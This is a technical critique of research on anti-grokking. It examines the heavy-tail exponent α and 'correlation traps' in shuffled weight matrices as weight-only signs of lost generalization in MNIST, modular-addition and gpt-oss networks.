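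The equilibrium account is therefore consistent with the clearest cases of anti-grokking, which occurred with little or no weight decay. It is also consistent with short lapses and with a small decline toward the typical accuracy on MNIST. It can explain ungrokking too, since removing training examples lets more poor solutions fit. Because the account fits so many outcomes, it is hard to test without separate estimates of the volumes.

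Addition modulo 67 is a fair task for testing this account because Zhang and colleagues have already estimated the volumes. The test would need steady noise, enough weight decay to make the weight norm level off, and two sets of runs, one starting from memorizing networks and the other from grokked ones. If the account is right, both sets should settle at the same high test accuracy. It would be refuted if both settled at low test accuracy at a training loss where most of the volume belongs to generalizing solutions. If each set stayed near its initial test accuracy, the runs would not have reached equilibrium and the result would be inconclusive. None of the published anti-grokking experiments meets these conditions. Prakash and Martin's modular-addition runs use the most similar task, but their weight decay is unknown.

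## The heavy-tail exponent of a layer's weights as a sign of lost generalization

Measuring test accuracy requires test data, which people who download a trained network often lack. Prakash and Martin therefore looked for a sign of lost generalization in the weights alone. They first tried the heavy-tail exponent, α, which describes how quickly the largest eigenvalues of a layer's weight matrix become rarer as their size increases. In June 2025, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* presented α as the only measure tested that separated all three phases of the MNIST run. By February 2026, Prakash and Martin were calling it a secondary signal, and their later paper on overfitting bases its diagnosis on shuffled weight matrices instead. They probably made this change because α moved in the opposite direction in the modular-addition experiments.

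### The spectrum of a weight matrix

Take a layer whose weight matrix W has N rows and M columns, transposed if necessary so that N is at least as large as M. Its weight spectrum consists of the M eigenvalues of

X = WᵀW/N

Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the weights act along one direction. The average eigenvalue equals the average squared weight, so the spectrum shows how a layer's squared weight norm divides among directions. In the MNIST network, the first layer (784 by 200) and the second (200 by 200) each have 200 eigenvalues. The output layer has only ten, too few for a useful fit.

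Purely random weights also produce a spread of eigenvalues, because some directions end up stronger than others by chance. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes this spread for large matrices whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². All the eigenvalues then lie between two edges,

λ₋ = σ²(1 − 1/√Q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + 1/√Q)², with Q = N/M

and their density between the edges is proportional to √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋))/λ. For the first MNIST layer, Q is 784/200, or 3.92. At unit variance, its eigenvalues should lie between 0.24 and 2.27. For the second layer, Q is 1 and the range is 0 to 4. These edges are exact only for infinitely large matrices, but in matrices of this size the largest eigenvalue typically strays from the upper edge by less than 0.1.

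The edges scale with the variance of the weights. When the starting weights are multiplied by 8, the first layer's variance is about 0.027 at the start of training, so its upper edge is near 0.062. If an eigenvalue later appears far above the edge for the layer's current variance, either the weights have become correlated or a few of them have become very large.

### Fitting a power law to the largest eigenvalues

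In trained networks, the largest eigenvalues often extend well beyond the Marchenko–Pastur range. The exponent α comes from fitting a power law to these eigenvalues, assuming that their density falls as λ^(−α) above some starting value λ_min. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If 100 eigenvalues follow a power law that starts at 1, the largest is typically around 10 when α is 3, around 100 when α is 2, and around 10,000 when α is 1.5.

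For n eigenvalues at or above λ_min, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

Suppose the tail consists of the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 and starts at 1. Their natural logarithms are 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which add up to 4.16, so α is 1 + 4/4.16, or about 1.96. α depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues, so multiplying every weight in the layer by the same number leaves it unchanged. This is an advantage over the weight norm, which depends directly on the initialization scale.

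The estimate of α is sensitive to the choice of λ_min. Starting the same tail at 2 leaves three values and gives an α of 2.44, while starting it at 4 leaves two and gives 3.89. The same spectrum can therefore give an α on either side of 2. Four eigenvalues are far too few for a reliable fit, but longer tails also leave some uncertainty. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of values in the tail, or about 0.14 when α is 2 and n is 50. This is only a guide, because the formula assumes independent values and the eigenvalues of a matrix are not independent.

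WeightWatcher, the software that Prakash and Martin use, chooses λ_min automatically. It fits α for each possible value of λ_min, computes the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fit (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance), and keeps the value with the smallest distance. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) show a layer of VGG19, an image classifier, where two quite different values of λ_min fit almost equally well. They write that such near-ties are not uncommon. During a long training run, a small change in the weights could switch which value is chosen and make α jump.

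### Why an exponent of 2 is supposed to be ideal

Martin and Michael Mahoney developed heavy-tailed self-regularization, the theory behind this use of α. The theory assumes that training builds correlations among a layer's weights and that these concentrate in the directions with the largest eigenvalues. A heavier tail should then mean that the layer has learned more. Under the theory, a layer with α above about 6 is nearly random, one between 2 and 6 is normally trained, and one below 2 is overfit. At exactly 2, the layer has supposedly learned as much as it can without overfitting.

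The support for these ranges is mainly empirical. Martin and Hinrichs report that 80% to 90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks have an α between 2 and 6. They also cite surveys of hundreds of published models, in which α, or a version of it that includes the largest eigenvalue, predicted trends in test accuracy. Martin co-wrote much of that work. The surveys also provide little evidence on whether an α below 2 indicates lost generalization, because the best models rarely have such layers and a pattern among layers between 2 and 6 may not hold below 2.

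The mean of a power-law spectrum becomes infinite at α = 2, and its variance is already infinite at α = 3. Martin and Hinrichs justify the boundary at 2 by saying that the variance becomes infinite below it, but their argument still works if it uses the mean instead. The average eigenvalue equals the average squared weight, so an α below 2 corresponds to weights with infinite variance. A real layer has finitely many weights and nothing in it is infinite, but a few eigenvalues can account for most of its squared norm. Martin and Hinrichs call such a layer atypical and expect it to represent the training data better than new data. That expectation needs separate evidence, because a simple general rule might also use only a few directions.

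SETOL ("semi-empirical theory of learning") is an attempt to derive the ideal value from statistical physics. The trained layer is treated as a teacher, and the students are random matrices with a similar spectrum. The layer's quality is the average overlap between student and teacher. To calculate it, Martin and Hinrichs assume that everything the layer has learned about the general task lies in the directions of the tail, and that the tail eigenvalues, suitably scaled, multiply to 1. For example, 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.25 multiply to 1, but including a fifth value of 0.1 would lower the product to 0.1.

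The product condition gives a second way to locate the start of the tail, without fitting a power law. Martin and Hinrichs report that the two starting points agree best when α is close to 2, both in a small three-layer network and in several large published models. This agreement is interesting because the two calculations use the eigenvalues differently. Martin and Hinrichs conjecture that a layer with α near 2 and matching starting points generalizes as well as its architecture and data allow, but they acknowledge that SETOL itself does not require α to be 2 for the best quality.

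Their derivation of α as a measure of quality is weaker. In the model they use for α = 2, quality depends on the largest eigenvalue. They then assume, "just for illustrative purposes", that the logarithm of this eigenvalue is proportional to 1/α, and conclude that a smaller α means higher quality. They therefore assume much of what they conclude. The derivation also gives no reason for quality to fall once α drops below 2, and they extend the formula only to values of 2 and above.

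Some direct evidence for the lower range comes from their small network, where reducing the batch size or raising the learning rate led to worse performance and a small α. But both changes make training noisier, which could reduce accuracy and α independently. A more convincing experiment would lower α without changing the noise.

### Opposite movements in the two networks

The MNIST runs mostly follow the theory, while the modular-addition runs do not. The table gives α for both, including the MNIST experiment with smaller starting weights:

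| Network and layer | Before grokking | Grokked | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| MNIST with multiplier 4, average | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Modular addition, embedding | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Modular addition, average of eight layers | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

In the MNIST network, the second layer's α approached 2 well before the first layer's. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* proposes that this explains the pre-grokking phase. Some layers have learned enough to fit the training data, but at least one is still close to random, and the network can't generalize until that layer catches up. The control run with weight decay also fits the theory, because α leveled off near 2 while test accuracy stayed near its peak.

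But at peak accuracy, the MNIST network had an average α of 2.9 (standard deviation 0.2), above the supposed optimum of 2, and its first layer was at 3.6. Prakash and Martin nevertheless describe the average at peak accuracy as about 2 in both networks. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the MNIST layers, trained without weight decay, reach 2 only late in training, when test accuracy is already falling, and suggest that the small dataset causes the delay.

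The value of 0.9 for the first layer is also odd, since the formula for α always gives a result above 1. An exponent this low is possible only if the fit also imposes an upper limit on the eigenvalues, which WeightWatcher can select. An α this low no longer describes a tail in the usual sense, and its exact value probably shows little more than that the eigenvalues are very uneven.

In modular addition, α fell toward 2 as the network grokked, then rose when test accuracy dropped. One late checkpoint had an α of 3.1 for the embedding, and the late-phase average was 3.6. Across all eight layers, the late average of 3.9 was well within one standard deviation of the pre-grokking average of 4.1. Average α is therefore not enough to tell which of these two networks had lost its generalizing solution and which had not yet found it, although distinguishing those cases was the main advantage claimed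 for α in 2025.

The fixed threshold does no better. During the grokked phase, when test accuracy averaged 97%, four of the eight layers had an average α below 2, the lowest at 1.56. After test accuracy fell, the lowest layer average was 3.17. Applied literally, the rule would label half the layers as overfit while the network generalized and none after it stopped. Prakash and Martin write that selected layers fall below 2 in the late phase, but none of the layer averages they list for that phase is below 2.

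They suggest that the modular-addition network is strongly overfit in every phase, because a power law with an exponent far below 2 seems to describe its entire spectrum. If so, "overfit" does not have its usual meaning here, since the network answers nearly all unseen pairs correctly at its peak. They also warn that the late fits may be unreliable because the spectra are so irregular. That warning is reasonable, but it means that α is least trustworthy in the late phase, which it is supposed to detect.

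The addition rule may explain the low α at the peak more simply. Representing a number by waves of three frequencies takes six directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. In the grokked network, these frequencies hold about 89% of the energy of the number embeddings, so the six largest eigenvalues must hold at least that share of the total. On average, each is then about 150 times as large as each remaining eigenvalue. A fit to such a spectrum can easily give a small α, even though the spectrum looks more like a few large values above a low background than a smooth tail. After the collapse, these frequencies no longer dominate, and the spectrum has probably become more even. If so, a small α in the embedding is a sign of the rule, and the later rise in α shows that components other than the rule's have grown.

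### Other measures of progress

On the MNIST network, Prakash and Martin compared α with the weight norm and three measures from Golechha's 2024 study. Activation sparsity is the share of unit outputs that fall below a chosen threshold, averaged over the training examples. Absolute weight entropy is −Σ|w| ln|w| over the weights. Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much setting 10% of the weights to zero changes the output probabilities on the training examples.

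According to Prakash and Martin, all four measures fail to detect the collapse. The claim holds for circuit complexity, which stayed low and nearly flat until some noise at the very end. Activation sparsity dipped slightly near the peak in test accuracy and then kept rising. The control run with weight decay had a similar dip, but its accuracy held up, so the dip cannot be used to predict a collapse.

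The other two measures do respond to the collapse. Absolute weight entropy fell sharply, but Prakash and Martin reject it because Golechha had linked a sharp fall to the start of generalization, so the same change would indicate both the start and the loss of generalization. A few very large weights probably caused the fall. A weight of size 0.1 adds 0.23 to the entropy, while the extreme first-layer weight of −14.78 subtracts about 40, enough to cancel the contribution of about 170 such small weights.

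In the runs with an initialization multiplier of 4, the average weight norm was about 60% higher in the late phase than in either earlier phase. The norm therefore distinguishes networks that have not yet grokked from those that have collapsed, which average α fails to do in modular addition. It is less useful without the training history, because the normal range depends on the initialization multiplier and no single value marks a norm as too large.

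Prakash and Martin argue that α avoids this problem because theory gives it a universal threshold of 2. The modular-addition results undermine that argument. The comparison with the other four measures covers only MNIST, and running all five on modular addition would show whether any of them behaves consistently across the two tasks.

A spectrum can also change without any change in generalization. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* tracks a spectral entropy that falls during grokking, but reports that it also falls in simple feed-forward networks that do not grok. A measure needs to be tested on such networks as well as on networks that change phase.

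### Whether the exponent gives advance warning

A sign that appears before test accuracy collapses would let an experimenter stop training in time. The 2025 abstract says that an α below 2 "invariably" signals a coming collapse, and the text says that the drop in α "directly precedes and coincides with" the drop in test accuracy. In February 2026, Prakash and Martin wrote that α falls below 2 "just after" the significant drop in accuracy. The same paper still calls α an early warning and says that a value below 2 foreshadows the collapse.

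The reported averages favor the later account of the timing. The average α was 2.9 at one million steps, when test accuracy was highest, and 1.1 by ten million. If α fell at a steady rate on a logarithmic time scale, the average crossed 2 at about 3.2 million steps and the second layer crossed it at about 2 million. By then, accuracy had been falling for at least a million steps. The real curves may be less regular, but the average was still close to 3 at peak accuracy, so it cannot have crossed the threshold before then.

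Watching for any decline in α would not help either, because in the MNIST network α was also falling while test accuracy improved. A higher threshold, such as 2.5 for the second layer, might give an earlier signal, but an experimenter would have to fix it before seeing the test curve and then apply it to new runs.

An α below 2 can also be a false alarm. In the run with weight decay, α stayed around 2 for a long time while test accuracy remained near its peak. Even with a standard error of only 0.1 or 0.2, estimates for such a network would often fall below 2 with no collapse afterward. To support the claim of early warning, a study would need to report, for each run, when α first crossed a fixed threshold and when accuracy first fell by a fixed amount. It would also need to include runs in which accuracy never fell. The ten MNIST runs could supply the two times, but the published averages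 do not give them for each run.

### Doubts about the power law itself

The fitting procedure returns an α whether or not the eigenvalues follow a power law. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, used the Hill estimator to test whether the large singular values of trained networks follow one. Eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of singular values, so if one set follows a power law, the other does too. The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of the largest values relative to a cutoff, much like the formula for α, and the analyst repeats the calculation for many cutoffs. For a power law, the estimate stays about the same over a wide range of cutoffs. In the small example above, it would keep changing with the cutoff.

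Thamm and colleagues conclude that a tail exponent cannot in general describe the large singular values, but their other results support part of the theory behind α. Most singular values and their vectors look random, and only the vectors of the largest values deviate, which suggests that these values may carry what the network has learned. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether one exponent can summarize the largest values.

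Martin and Hinrichs attribute failures to find power laws to methods that do not estimate α and the start of the tail together. Estimating them together gives the best available fit, but that fit can still be poor. They also note that for transformers, the distance between the fit and the data is often a better guide to model quality than α. If a spectrum does not follow a power law, an approximate slope may still describe it usefully, but the reason for treating α = 2 as special no longer applies.

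A more basic problem is that α can change even when the function the network computes does not. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive constant and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant leaves every output the same. Using widely different constants for different units would give the first layer a very heavy tail and push its α below 2, with no change in test accuracy. No threshold on α can therefore be valid for all weight settings. A threshold could still work for the settings that ordinary training reaches, but this has to be shown separately for each kind of training.

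The threshold may mislead after long training with Adam and no weight decay. Martin and Hinrichs stress that α is meaningful only when the heavy tail comes from correlations among many weights, and that a few huge weights can produce a similar tail. The collapsed MNIST network has such weights. One is −14.78, and its square divided by 784 is about 0.28, so this weight alone guarantees an eigenvalue more than four times the first layer's upper edge at the start of training. The network's low α could therefore reflect weights that have drifted far from zero rather than excess learned correlations. Capping the largest weights and then recomputing both α and test accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

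Martin and Hinrichs advise against training a network to reach a target α, because the easiest way to lower α is to enlarge a few weights, which would meet the target without improving the network. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, which Martin also co-wrote, nevertheless suggests adding a term to the loss that pushes α toward 2.

Martin developed WeightWatcher and runs Calculation Consulting, his listed affiliation on these papers, so he has a professional interest in the tool's success. The software is open source, and outside researchers can recompute α from saved weights. The most useful check would compare α with test accuracy in long runs that someone else trained, including runs that stayed accurate.

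## Outliers in shuffled weight matrices as a sign of overfitting

Prakash and Martin now rely less on α than on a measurement they take after randomly shuffling each layer's weights. If the weights are ordinary, the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix should follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. An eigenvalue that still lies far outside the law's range is called a correlation trap, an idea Martin and Hinrichs first proposed as part of SETOL. The number of traps is more consistent than α, rising as test accuracy falls in all three networks that Prakash and Martin trained. But a trap means only that a layer contains some unusually large weights, and removing traps has so far restored only part of the lost accuracy.

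### Counting the traps

The procedure requires a saved checkpoint but no data:

1. Shuffle all the entries of a layer's weight matrix into random positions.
2. Compute the weight spectrum of the shuffled matrix.
3. Fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to the main body of the spectrum by adjusting its variance. The fit gives an upper edge.
4. Count the eigenvalues that lie above the edge plus a small margin. The margin allows for random fluctuations of the largest eigenvalue in a matrix of finite size.
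5. Repeat with new shuffles, because the count varies slightly from one shuffle to the next.

The edge increases with the variance of the weights, so the number of outliers, unlike the weight norm, does not depend on the weights' overall scale.

The table shows the average number of traps per layer in each phase:

| Network and layer | Before grokking | Grokked | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
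| MNIST without weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| MNIST without weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| MNIST with weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| MNIST with weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| MNIST with multiplier 4, average of three layers | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Modular addition, average of eight layers | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

In modular addition, all eight layers had traps after the fall, from three in the query and value matrices to seven in the embedding. Traps have a clear advantage over α here, because the average α was about the same before grokking and after the fall. In the two-hop network, traps appeared around the time the test loss reached its minimum.

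Small trap counts are harder to interpret, because networks that still generalize can have a few traps. The MNIST control run with weight decay ended with three, although its test accuracy stayed near its peak. In a robustness check reported in the December version, Prakash and Martin took five MNIST checkpoints from each phase and shuffled each one 25 times. The counts, apparently totals over all three weight matrices, averaged 0 before grokking, 2.3 in the grokked phase and 34.0 after test accuracy fell.

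The traps in the grokked phase could be an early warning of overfitting or a false alarm. Test accuracy eventually fell in every run without weight decay, so those runs do not show how often a few traps appear in a network that keeps its accuracy.

The robustness check also gives much higher late outlier counts than the table. The output layer has only ten eigenvalues, so at least 24 of the 34 outliers must come from the first two layers, where the table shows 8.5. Prakash and Martin may have used different checkpoints or detection settings for the two.

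The edge may also be uncertain late in training. Prakash and Martin measured how far the first layer's shuffled spectrum departs from the best-fitting Marchenko–Pastur law, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The gap was 1.2% before grokking, 1.1% in the grokked network and 13.5% after ten million steps. An ordinary significance test would be unreliable because eigenvalues are spaced more evenly than independent numbers, so Prakash and Martin compared the result with 1,000 random Gaussian matrices of the same shape. None of these had a gap as large as 13.5%.

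Removing the outliers and refitting the law still left a gap of 7.6%. If the main body of the spectrum does not follow the law, the fitted edge is not a natural boundary, and the number of eigenvalues beyond it can depend on details of the fit.

### What a shuffled matrix can reveal

*A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) points out that shuffling a layer's weights preserves their values and removes only their learned arrangement. The expected number of traps therefore depends only on the layer's shape and the histogram of its weights. Scrambling a grokked network's weights within each layer would destroy its ability to add without changing the expected number of traps.

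A check by Prakash and Martin supports this. Instead of shuffling the weights, they filled each matrix with independent random draws from the layer's own weights. The entries were therefore uncorrelated, but the late-phase matrices still had 33.8 outliers on average, compared with 34.0 after shuffling. The name "correlation trap" is misleading because the outliers come from the sizes of the weights, not from correlations among them.

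A single large weight is enough to cause one. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derive how the largest singular values of a random matrix change after the addition of a fixed matrix of low rank. For one unusual entry in an N-by-N layer whose other weights are Gaussian with variance 1, their formula puts the largest eigenvalue at

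(θ + 1/θ)², with θ = s/√N

where s is the size of the entry in standard deviations. The formula applies when θ is above 1. Otherwise, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge, which is 4.

In a 200-by-200 layer, an entry of 28.3 standard deviations makes θ equal to 2 and puts an eigenvalue at 2.5², or 6.25. An entry of 20 standard deviations puts it at 4.5, and one below about 14 has no visible effect. The December version shows an outlier near 6.3 in the second MNIST layer, which has this shape, shortly before the collapse. (Earlier versions give its position as 10^6.5. That is impossible if the weights have variance 1, because the 200 eigenvalues then add up to only 200.)

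Moderately large weights can also combine to form a trap. If a shuffle puts two weights of 13 standard deviations in the same row, they act like a single weight of 13√2, or about 18, which is large enough to produce an outlier. *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices* (2007) proves a general version of this for distributions with extremely heavy tails, showing that the largest entries determine the largest eigenvalues if the fourth moment of the entries is infinite.

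In February, Prakash and Martin attributed the traps to a large shift in the average weight. In a 200-by-200 layer, a shift of about 7% of a standard deviation is enough to cause an outlier. But a shift can add only one outlier per layer, so it cannot explain dozens. In the December version, they test the idea on a collapsed MNIST checkpoint with an average of 38.2 outliers. Subtracting each layer's mean reduced the average to 36.4.

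Prakash and Martin tested the largest weights in the same way. Setting them to zero left 22.8 outliers, a reduction of 40%, while a milder edit of the same weights left 37.6. They conclude that the traps "are more complex than just the largest weights" and that smaller weights contribute too.

Some outliers remain after the edit, so the edited weights do not explain all of them. But this does not show that traps contain information beyond the histogram of the weights, since shuffling preserves only that histogram. Setting more of the large weights to zero would eventually remove all the outliers. Setting only some of these weights to zero can also lower the fitted edge, which makes the next-largest weights stand out more.

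Prakash and Martin prefer counting traps to inspecting the largest weights directly, because the Marchenko–Pastur law provides a threshold, while any cutoff on the weights would be arbitrary. This is a practical advantage, but kurtosis summarizes the tails of the weight distribution without a cutoff. Comparing kurtosis with the trap count over the same runs would show whether the spectrum adds anything useful to it.

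Like α, the trap count can change even when what the network computes does not. In an attention head, the value and output matrices multiply each other directly, so rotating one and reversing the rotation in the other leaves every output unchanged. In a head with 32 dimensions, like those in the modular-addition transformer, a typical rotation would spread a weight of 28.3 standard deviations over 32 weights of about 5 standard deviations each, which are too small to cause an outlier on their own.

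The trap counts are consistent with the weights drifting under Adam, because drift produces the very large weights that cause traps. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* also associates traps with prolonged training and aggressive learning rates, and notes that weight decay can help. If this explanation is right, drift causes both the traps and the fall in test accuracy, and a particular trap may have little effect on the network's answers.

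### Removing traps one at a time

Prakash and Martin test whether a trap does harm by replacing it with random numbers and testing the network again. A trap corresponds to one singular component of the shuffled matrix, a pattern given by one vector over the rows and one over the columns. They map this component back to the weights' original positions before changing the network.

In the example with one weight of 28.3 standard deviations, the formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi imply that the trap component accounts for about 26.5 of them. Removing the trap therefore mostly shrinks that one weight, though it also slightly changes the weights that shared its row or column after the shuffle. This makes the effect of removing a trap easy to confuse with the effect of shrinking large weights in general.

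Prakash and Martin also developed a score that needs no labeled data. They run each network with and without the trap on random inputs, using random tokens for the transformers and Gaussian noise for the MNIST network. The score is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of output probabilities, a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are identical.

In the three networks, the correlations between this score and the change in test error were 0.85, 0.90 and 0.71. Random inputs can therefore reveal which traps most affect a network's answers on real inputs. But the score does not indicate whether a trap helps or hurts, as the December version acknowledges, so finding that out requires a test with labeled examples.

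The direction of the change in test accuracy matters because removing most traps either reduced accuracy further or barely changed it. A high score therefore often marks a component the network still needs. The May version called a trap "harmful" if replacing it changed test accuracy in either direction, so a trap could count as harmful even if the network did worse without it. The December version distinguishes harmful traps from useful and inert ones.

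At least one trap in the collapsed MNIST network seemed harmful, because replacing it in the first layer substantially reduced the network's tendency to label images as 5. However, when Prakash and Martin removed such a trap and continued training, it usually came back. The same data, loss and optimizer evidently keep producing large weights, as the drift explanation predicts.

### Continuing training without the traps

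The most informative test starts from the collapsed MNIST network, which classified 50.33% of the test images correctly. Prakash and Martin trained it for another 3,000 epochs, or 15,000 steps, and compared trap removal with two alternatives:

| Treatment | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.75% |
| Edit of the largest weights, matched in size to the trap removal | 58.92% |
| Trap removal | 64.46% |

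Trap removal also brought training accuracy back to 100%. Ordinary training for the same time had almost no effect. This difference is good evidence that the removed components, at least as a group, were contributing to the errors.

If the main network peaked near 88.8%, the average for the MNIST networks with smaller starting weights in their grokked phase, the treatment recovered only a little over a third of the lost accuracy. The matched edit of the largest weights achieved about 60% of the treatment's improvement over untreated training, so much of the benefit comes from reducing extreme weights. The remaining 5.5 points suggest that the trap procedure also finds harmful combinations of smaller weights.

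The treated network had only 2.2 outliers left, compared with 37.8 without treatment. This nearly matches the count in the grokked phase, but the network's accuracy was still about 24 points below the grokked average. A network can therefore have few outliers and still generalize poorly. It may have needed more than 15,000 steps to recover, or the remaining damage may involve weights that are too small to produce outliers. Continuing the treatment for a few hundred thousand steps would help distinguish these explanations. Turning on ordinary weight decay at the same checkpoint in a separate run would show whether the more elaborate procedure is necessary.

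### When an outlying direction harms predictions

Prakash and Martin's theoretical argument for why traps might cause harm is about averaging. If a quantity depends on many directions of similar strength, their random variations largely cancel. If one direction is much stronger than the rest, its peculiarities can dominate. They write the variance of such a quantity as

Σ λᵢ·(b·vᵢ)²

where λᵢ is the strength of direction vᵢ and b describes how strongly the quantity depends on each direction.

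Suppose that 199 directions have a strength of 1 and one has a strength of 100. The strong direction contributes 100/299, or about a third, of the variance in a quantity that depends equally on all 200, but none of the variance in a quantity that doesn't depend on it. An outlier is therefore harmful only if it overlaps with something that matters for the task. The December version now claims that traps mark directions worth testing, and no longer claims that a trap by itself makes the test error unreliable.

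*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2025) solves a simpler problem in which an outlying direction can increase the test error. The problem is linear regression with d input features and n training examples. The inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + γ. This direction is the spike, and γ is its strength. The label is β·x, where β has length 1. When there are more features than examples, many rules fit the training data exactly, and the model uses the one with the smallest norm.

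If c = d/n is above 1 and the labels have no noise, the test error is

(1 − 1/c)·[1 + a²·γ(c² − 2c − γ)/(γ + c)²]

Here a measures how well β aligns with the spike. It is 1 if the label depends only on the spike direction and 0 if the label doesn't depend on that direction at all. Alignment increases the error when γ is below c(c − 2) and reduces it when γ is above. With four features per example (c = 4), the threshold is 4 × 2 = 8.

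A weak spike does not stand out from the rest of the data's spectrum. Prakash and Martin use a detection threshold of √c, which is 2 for c = 4, so a spike is both detectable and harmful when its strength is between 2 and 8. Li and Sonthalia use a stricter threshold of (1 + √c)², or 9, where the spike contributes as much to the data as the noise does. By that criterion, every detectable spike at c = 4 is beneficial, and a harmful range exists only when c is above about 4.21. The formula of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi supports the lower threshold, since it puts an eigenvalue at 2.5 for a spike of strength 4, above the spectrum's edge at 2.25.

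For c = 4, the results are:

| Spike strength | Detectable | Error if the label follows the spike | Error if it does not | First error as a share of label variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.96 | 0.75 | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 0.94 | 0.75 | 19% |
| 8 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 8% |
| 20 | Yes | 0.44 | 0.75 | 2% |

The spike is "harmful" here only in the sense that it can raise the absolute error. A label that follows a strong spike also varies more, and the last column shows that the error relative to this variance falls steadily as the spike strengthens. This relative error is always below the 75% for a label that does not follow the spike. The absolute error can still be large when there are many features per example. With c = 100 and a spike strength of 100, it is about 25 for a label that follows the spike and about 1 for one that does not.

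The regression result is only an analogy for correlation traps, because its spike is in the input data, while a trap comes from a layer's weights. The model also goes directly to the smallest-norm fit, so it cannot show generalization decaying during training. But it does show that a stronger outlier can be less harmful than a weaker one. A trap's size is therefore not a reliable measure of its harm, and the only way to determine that harm is to test the network's behavior.

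### Traps in two released language models

Prakash and Martin also scanned gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. They report many traps, with counts for each layer. In February, they had cited the many layers in these models with α below 2 as a sign of possible problems and mentioned traps without showing the counts. The abstract in the ICML program describes the traps in large models as "indicating potentially harmful overfitting".

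That interpretation has little support so far. Prakash and Martin did not test whether any of these traps affects the models' answers, and they describe the scan as "screening evidence only" in their limitations section. The published profiles cover only these two models, so they do not show whether the counts are unusual for models of this size. A useful comparison would include several models of similar size with known differences in how well they generalize.

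The traps suggest that some layers contain very uneven weights. In a square layer with 4,000 rows, a single weight must reach about 63 standard deviations to cause an outlier, compared with 14 in a layer with 200 rows. A trap in a large layer therefore requires either an extremely large weight or many moderately large ones that combine after the shuffle. Neither is evidence of overfitting on its own, because the network may need large weights to answer correctly.

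If a scan of a downloaded model finds many traps, the user should test the model further. The random-input score, which requires only the model's weights, can identify the traps that affect the outputs most. To find out whether those traps are harmful, the user still needs labeled examples from a relevant task. With such examples, measuring accuracy answers the main question more reliably than the scan does. The scan may still help locate a problem, and Prakash and Martin suggest using it to choose which layers to test before fine-tuning.

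The absence of traps does not show that a network generalizes well. The MNIST networks had none before grokking, when their test accuracy was about 49%. The method is probably most useful during training, when the developer can compare each checkpoint with earlier ones from the same run. A sudden rise in the number of traps would be a reason to check accuracy on held-out data and perhaps return to an earlier checkpoint. The false alarm rate is unknown, because the published runs include only one setting in which test accuracy stayed near its peak, and traps appeared there too.

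The May version also suggests that regulators could use traps as an "unbiased way" to assess a model's safety. The same paper warns against using trap counts as universal safety scores, and I find the warning more convincing. A regulator would learn little about a model's behavior from the counts, and a developer could remove some traps by rotating the attention matrices without changing the model's answers.
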